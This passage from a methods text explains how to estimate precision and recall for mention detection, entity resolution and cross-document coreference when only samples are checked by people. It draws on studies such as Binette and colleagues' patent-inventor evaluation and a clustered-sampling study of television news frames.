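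In structured tasks, the annotation itself produces the list of items to sample. In the evaluation of *ToMMeR* (2025), a system for finding mentions of people, things and technical terms, for example, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the system's spans were real mentions, and people checked 1,800 of the spans. A prediction-powered correction then lowered the estimated precision by about 2% on one collection and 5% on a biomedical one. This correction does not measure recall, because mentions that the system missed were not among the spans to be checked.

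One solution is to sample whole documents. Suppose a model finds an average of 4.0 event mentions per document in 2,000 reports. People then annotate another 50 random reports from scratch and find an average of 4.6, while the model finds 4.1 in the same 50 reports. The corrected average is 4.0 + (4.6 − 4.1) = 4.5, which accounts for the mentions the model missed. The same formula works for any quantity that a researcher can calculate separately for each document, such as the number of people killed.

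The sample size is then 50, however many mentions the reports contain, because errors within a document tend to be correlated. Broska and Howes used face recognition to estimate how often the prime minister appeared in Japanese television news, with 67,062 video frames from 2,266 broadcasts. When they treated the frames as independent, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 25 to 54% of the time. When they added up the errors within each broadcast and treated broadcasts as independent instead, coverage rose to between 93 and 95% in all but one setting, which had few labelled broadcasts and reached 88%.

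With 5% of the frames labelled by people, labelling a few broadcasts in full gave nearly twice the error of spreading the labels over many broadcasts. Coreference annotators can't take full advantage of this, because they have to read most of a document to link its mentions. But the result still suggests choosing many short documents over a few long ones when the project allows it.

Cross-document coreference is harder still, because a document can't be scored without the others that report the same event. In the closest work, *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, Binette, York and colleagues (2022) evaluated a system that decides which inventor names on US patents refer to the same person. They selected 100 inventors by drawing names at random, and two staff members independently recovered all of each inventor's patents. They removed wrong patents from the system's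 cluster, then searched the database for missing ones.

Scoring only the sampled clusters badly inflates precision. In the Doctor Who example, the correct clusters are {m1, m3, m4} and {m2}, and the annotator gives {m1, m3} and {m2, m4}. If a researcher samples only the first correct cluster, the false link between m2 and m4 is not counted because m2 is not in the sample, so precision appears to be 100% when it is 50%. In an experiment by Binette and colleagues with a true precision of 52%, this scoring always gave more than 80% and usually close to 100%.

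Their solution compares the correct links in the sampled clusters with all the links in the system's output:

precision = number of mentions × average of (correct links in the cluster / size of the cluster) / total links in the output

The average is over the sampled mentions, and dividing by cluster size corrects for random draws hitting large clusters more often. In the example, drawing m1, m3 or m4 gives 1/3 and drawing m2 gives 0, so the average is 1/4. With 4 mentions and 2 links in the output, precision is 4 × 1/4 / 2 = 0.5, which is the correct value. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024) extends the approach to B-cubed and other cluster measures.

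The staff started from the system's own clusters, and Binette and colleagues acknowledge that the results may be slightly too favourable because the staff won't have found every error. This would be a bigger problem with events, because two reports of one event may have no important words in common, whereas an inventor's patents usually carry similar names that a search can find.

Annotators for *ABCD-LINK* (2025), a project on links between passages in different documents, judged only links that a program suggested. To find out how many links the program missed, the project also had people label every link in about 10% of two collections. This is the most direct measure of recall, but it produced only 102 links in one collection and 80 in the other. If a program found 70% of 102 independent links, the 95% interval for its recall would run from about 61% to 79%, and dependence between links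 would make it wider.

These methods measure how good the links are. Correcting a finding that depends on the links, such as the number of separate protests in a year, would require sampling units that contain whole events, probably all the articles on a topic. Many collections have too few topics for that. The Richer EventCorefBank has only four, which is too few for any formula to produce a useful confidence interval.
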